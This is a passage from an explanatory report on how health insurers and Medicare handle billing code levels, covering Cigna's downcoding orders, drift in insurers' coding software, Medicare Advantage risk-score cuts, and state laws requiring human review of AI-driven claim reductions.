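Cigna had told Texas doctors that it would review each claim individually. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Consent Order* (2026), Cigna confirmed that it lowered codes based only on its internal assessment and left doctors to appeal with more information. The regulator found that this broke the state's law on claim payment. In March 2026 it fined Cigna $80,000 and ordered it to stop automatic reductions. Hille and Bazos (2026) reported in *Maryland orders Cigna to halt underpaying doctors or give cause* that Cigna also reprocessed the affected Maryland claims back to October 1.

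The policy appears to have continued elsewhere. In March Cigna said that the policy affected about 1 percent of the physicians in its national network, and that it would continue limited reviews in Maryland within the law. Becker's *Cigna debuts controversial downcoding policy, on hold for California HMO plans* reports that Cigna had put the policy on hold for its HMO plans in California while a state regulator reviewed it.

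Maryland had issued a similar order against Aetna in 2021, but found no such practice at the state's four other largest insurers when it investigated in late 2025. DistilINFO's *Anthem Pauses E/M Downcoding Policy Review* reported that Anthem Blue Cross had postponed an automatic downcoding policy in California until March 1, 2026.

### Why a blanket reduction hits correct claims

The earlier practice where q rose from 50 to 70 percent now bills 51,000 visits a year at level 4. Of these, 30,000 clearly merit that level, 15,000 are ambiguous visits that would have been billed at level 4 before the drift, and 6,000 are the result of the drift.

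If an insurer covered all of these visits and lowered every level 4 claim to level 3, it would save about $2.06 million to offset a rise of only $242,520. Lowering 6,000 claims at random would bring the total back to its old value, but about 3,500 of those reductions would fall on visits that clearly merited level 4. Selecting claims by diagnosis would do better only if the insurer could tell from the diagnosis which visits were clear-cut, but that information is usually in the note.

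Screening for outliers limits the number of doctors affected, but it flags doctors with unusually sick patients and misses drift that many practices share. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Bulletin 26-9* (2026) allows a more precise method. An insurer that reasonably suspects improper coding may dispute a claim and ask for more information. If an audit has shown a pattern of improper coding, the insurer may require records with each claim. Those records would protect the 30,000 clear visits, but the insurer and the practice would still need to agree on a rule for the ambiguous ones.

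### Drift in insurers' software

An insurer's software also chooses between defensible codes, and its choices can drift toward lower levels. Suppose it lowers 10 percent of the 21,000 ambiguous visits billed at level 4 one year and 20 percent the next. The practice would lose another $84,882 in the second year, and the insurer could defend every reduction.

Appeals provide little protection. Each one takes staff time and recovers about $40, so practices will let many reductions stand. If the insurer then retrains its software on the final outcomes, every reduction that nobody appealed will look like a correct decision. The share of appeals that succeed is also a poor measure of accuracy, because doctors choose which reductions to appeal.

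Insurers can use the same methods as operators. They can chart the share of claims that the software lowers, run each release on a fixed set of claims and notes, and have blinded reviewers read a random sample of reductions. A regulator could require the results by specialty, since a shift that affected only psychiatrists, for example, might not be visible in the total.

### Medicare Advantage's coding cut and its audits

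Medicare also cuts every Medicare Advantage plan's risk scores by 5.90 percent. The method is simple and needs no medical records, but the percentage is the same for plans that code lightly and plans that code heavily. In the table, the plans' members are assumed to be as healthy as people in traditional Medicare.

| Plan's scores before the cut, compared with traditional Medicare | After the cut |
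|---|---|
| 2% higher | 4.0% too low |
| 6.3% higher | About right |
| 20% higher | 12.9% too high |

MedPAC estimates that scores remain about 4 percent too high on average. The cut also leaves most of the incentive in place. In the earlier calculation, a diagnosis that adds 0.1 to a member's raw score brings a plan $113 a month, compared with $120 without the cut.

A larger cut for plans that code more heavily would be fairer to other plans and would weaken the incentive to code heavily. But CMS would have to measure each plan's coding reliably, which is hard for contracts with few members. A plan with unusually sick members could lose money for coding their conditions correctly.

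CMS audits diagnoses individually. Auditors choose a sample of a plan's members, ask for the records behind their diagnoses, and seek repayment where the records don't support them. Insurers have fought in court over whether CMS may project the error rate in a sample onto a whole contract. However that dispute ends, the audits find unsupported codes, so a plan that began choosing the higher-paying of two defensible diagnoses would pass.

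### State rules on AI in coding

The Indiana General Assembly's *House Enrolled Act No. 1271* (2026) regulates software used by both providers and insurers. A provider may not use an automated tool to submit a claim unless a provider or another person involved in preparing the claim has reviewed it. The law appears to prohibit fully autonomous billing for the health plans it covers, which do not include Medicaid. The Indiana State Medical Association's *New Indiana health care laws took effect July 1* describes the law mainly as a protection for physicians against insurers' use of AI.

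The act doesn't define "review," so a clerk who approves a thousand claims with one click might satisfy the review requirement. Such a review would do nothing to limit drift. The act also requires insurers to disclose when they use AI to lower a code, but it doesn't require providers to disclose when AI chose the original code.

The AMA's *State Advocacy Update* (2026) describes the law as prohibiting insurers from lowering a claim solely by automated means. The law's text prohibits this only for reductions "based on medical necessity." Another provision prohibits insurers from lowering a claim solely because of its diagnosis code.

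For plan years that begin after 2026, the act also shortens the time insurers have to recover an overpayment, generally from two years after payment to 180 days. In the earlier example of gradual drift, the CUSUM signaled in month 10. By the end of that month, insurers could no longer recover overpayments on claims paid in the first four months. Insurers in Indiana therefore have a stronger reason to detect changes early.

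The Illinois General Assembly's *Transparency in Downcoding Act*, which takes effect in 2028, allows software to flag claims but requires a person to make or review every reduction. It doesn't regulate providers' software, and it exempts employers' self-insured plans. A California bill on the subject stalled in committee in May 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 2431* (2026).

None of these three measures would reveal selection drift, because they regulate decisions on single claims. A rule aimed at drift would require vendors to report the codes each release assigns to a fixed set of notes, or require every claim to include the name and version of the software that coded it.

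### Making payment less sensitive to codes

Regulators could also reduce the amount of money that depends on the choice of code. If Medicare paid a single fee for levels 3 and 4, a fee of $113.38 would cost the same as the two current fees with 45 percent of visits at level 4. A rise to 51 percent would then not increase spending, and neither side would gain from software that favored one level. CMS's equal weights for the three diabetes categories in Medicare Advantage work the same way.

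The disadvantage is that visit levels also reflect how much work a patient needs. A practice where 60 percent of visits merited level 4 would lose about $6 a visit, or 5 percent, while one where only 30 percent did would gain the same amount. Practices might avoid complicated patients or spread their problems over several visits. A single fee also moves the incentive to the next boundary, since the step from level 4 to level 5 would be worth $79 instead of $57. A plan also still gains by recording diabetes in a member not previously diagnosed with it.

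A smaller change would keep separate fees but narrow the gap between them where coders disagree most. Regulators would first need to know how many visits are ambiguous at each boundary, which a blinded double-coding study could measure.
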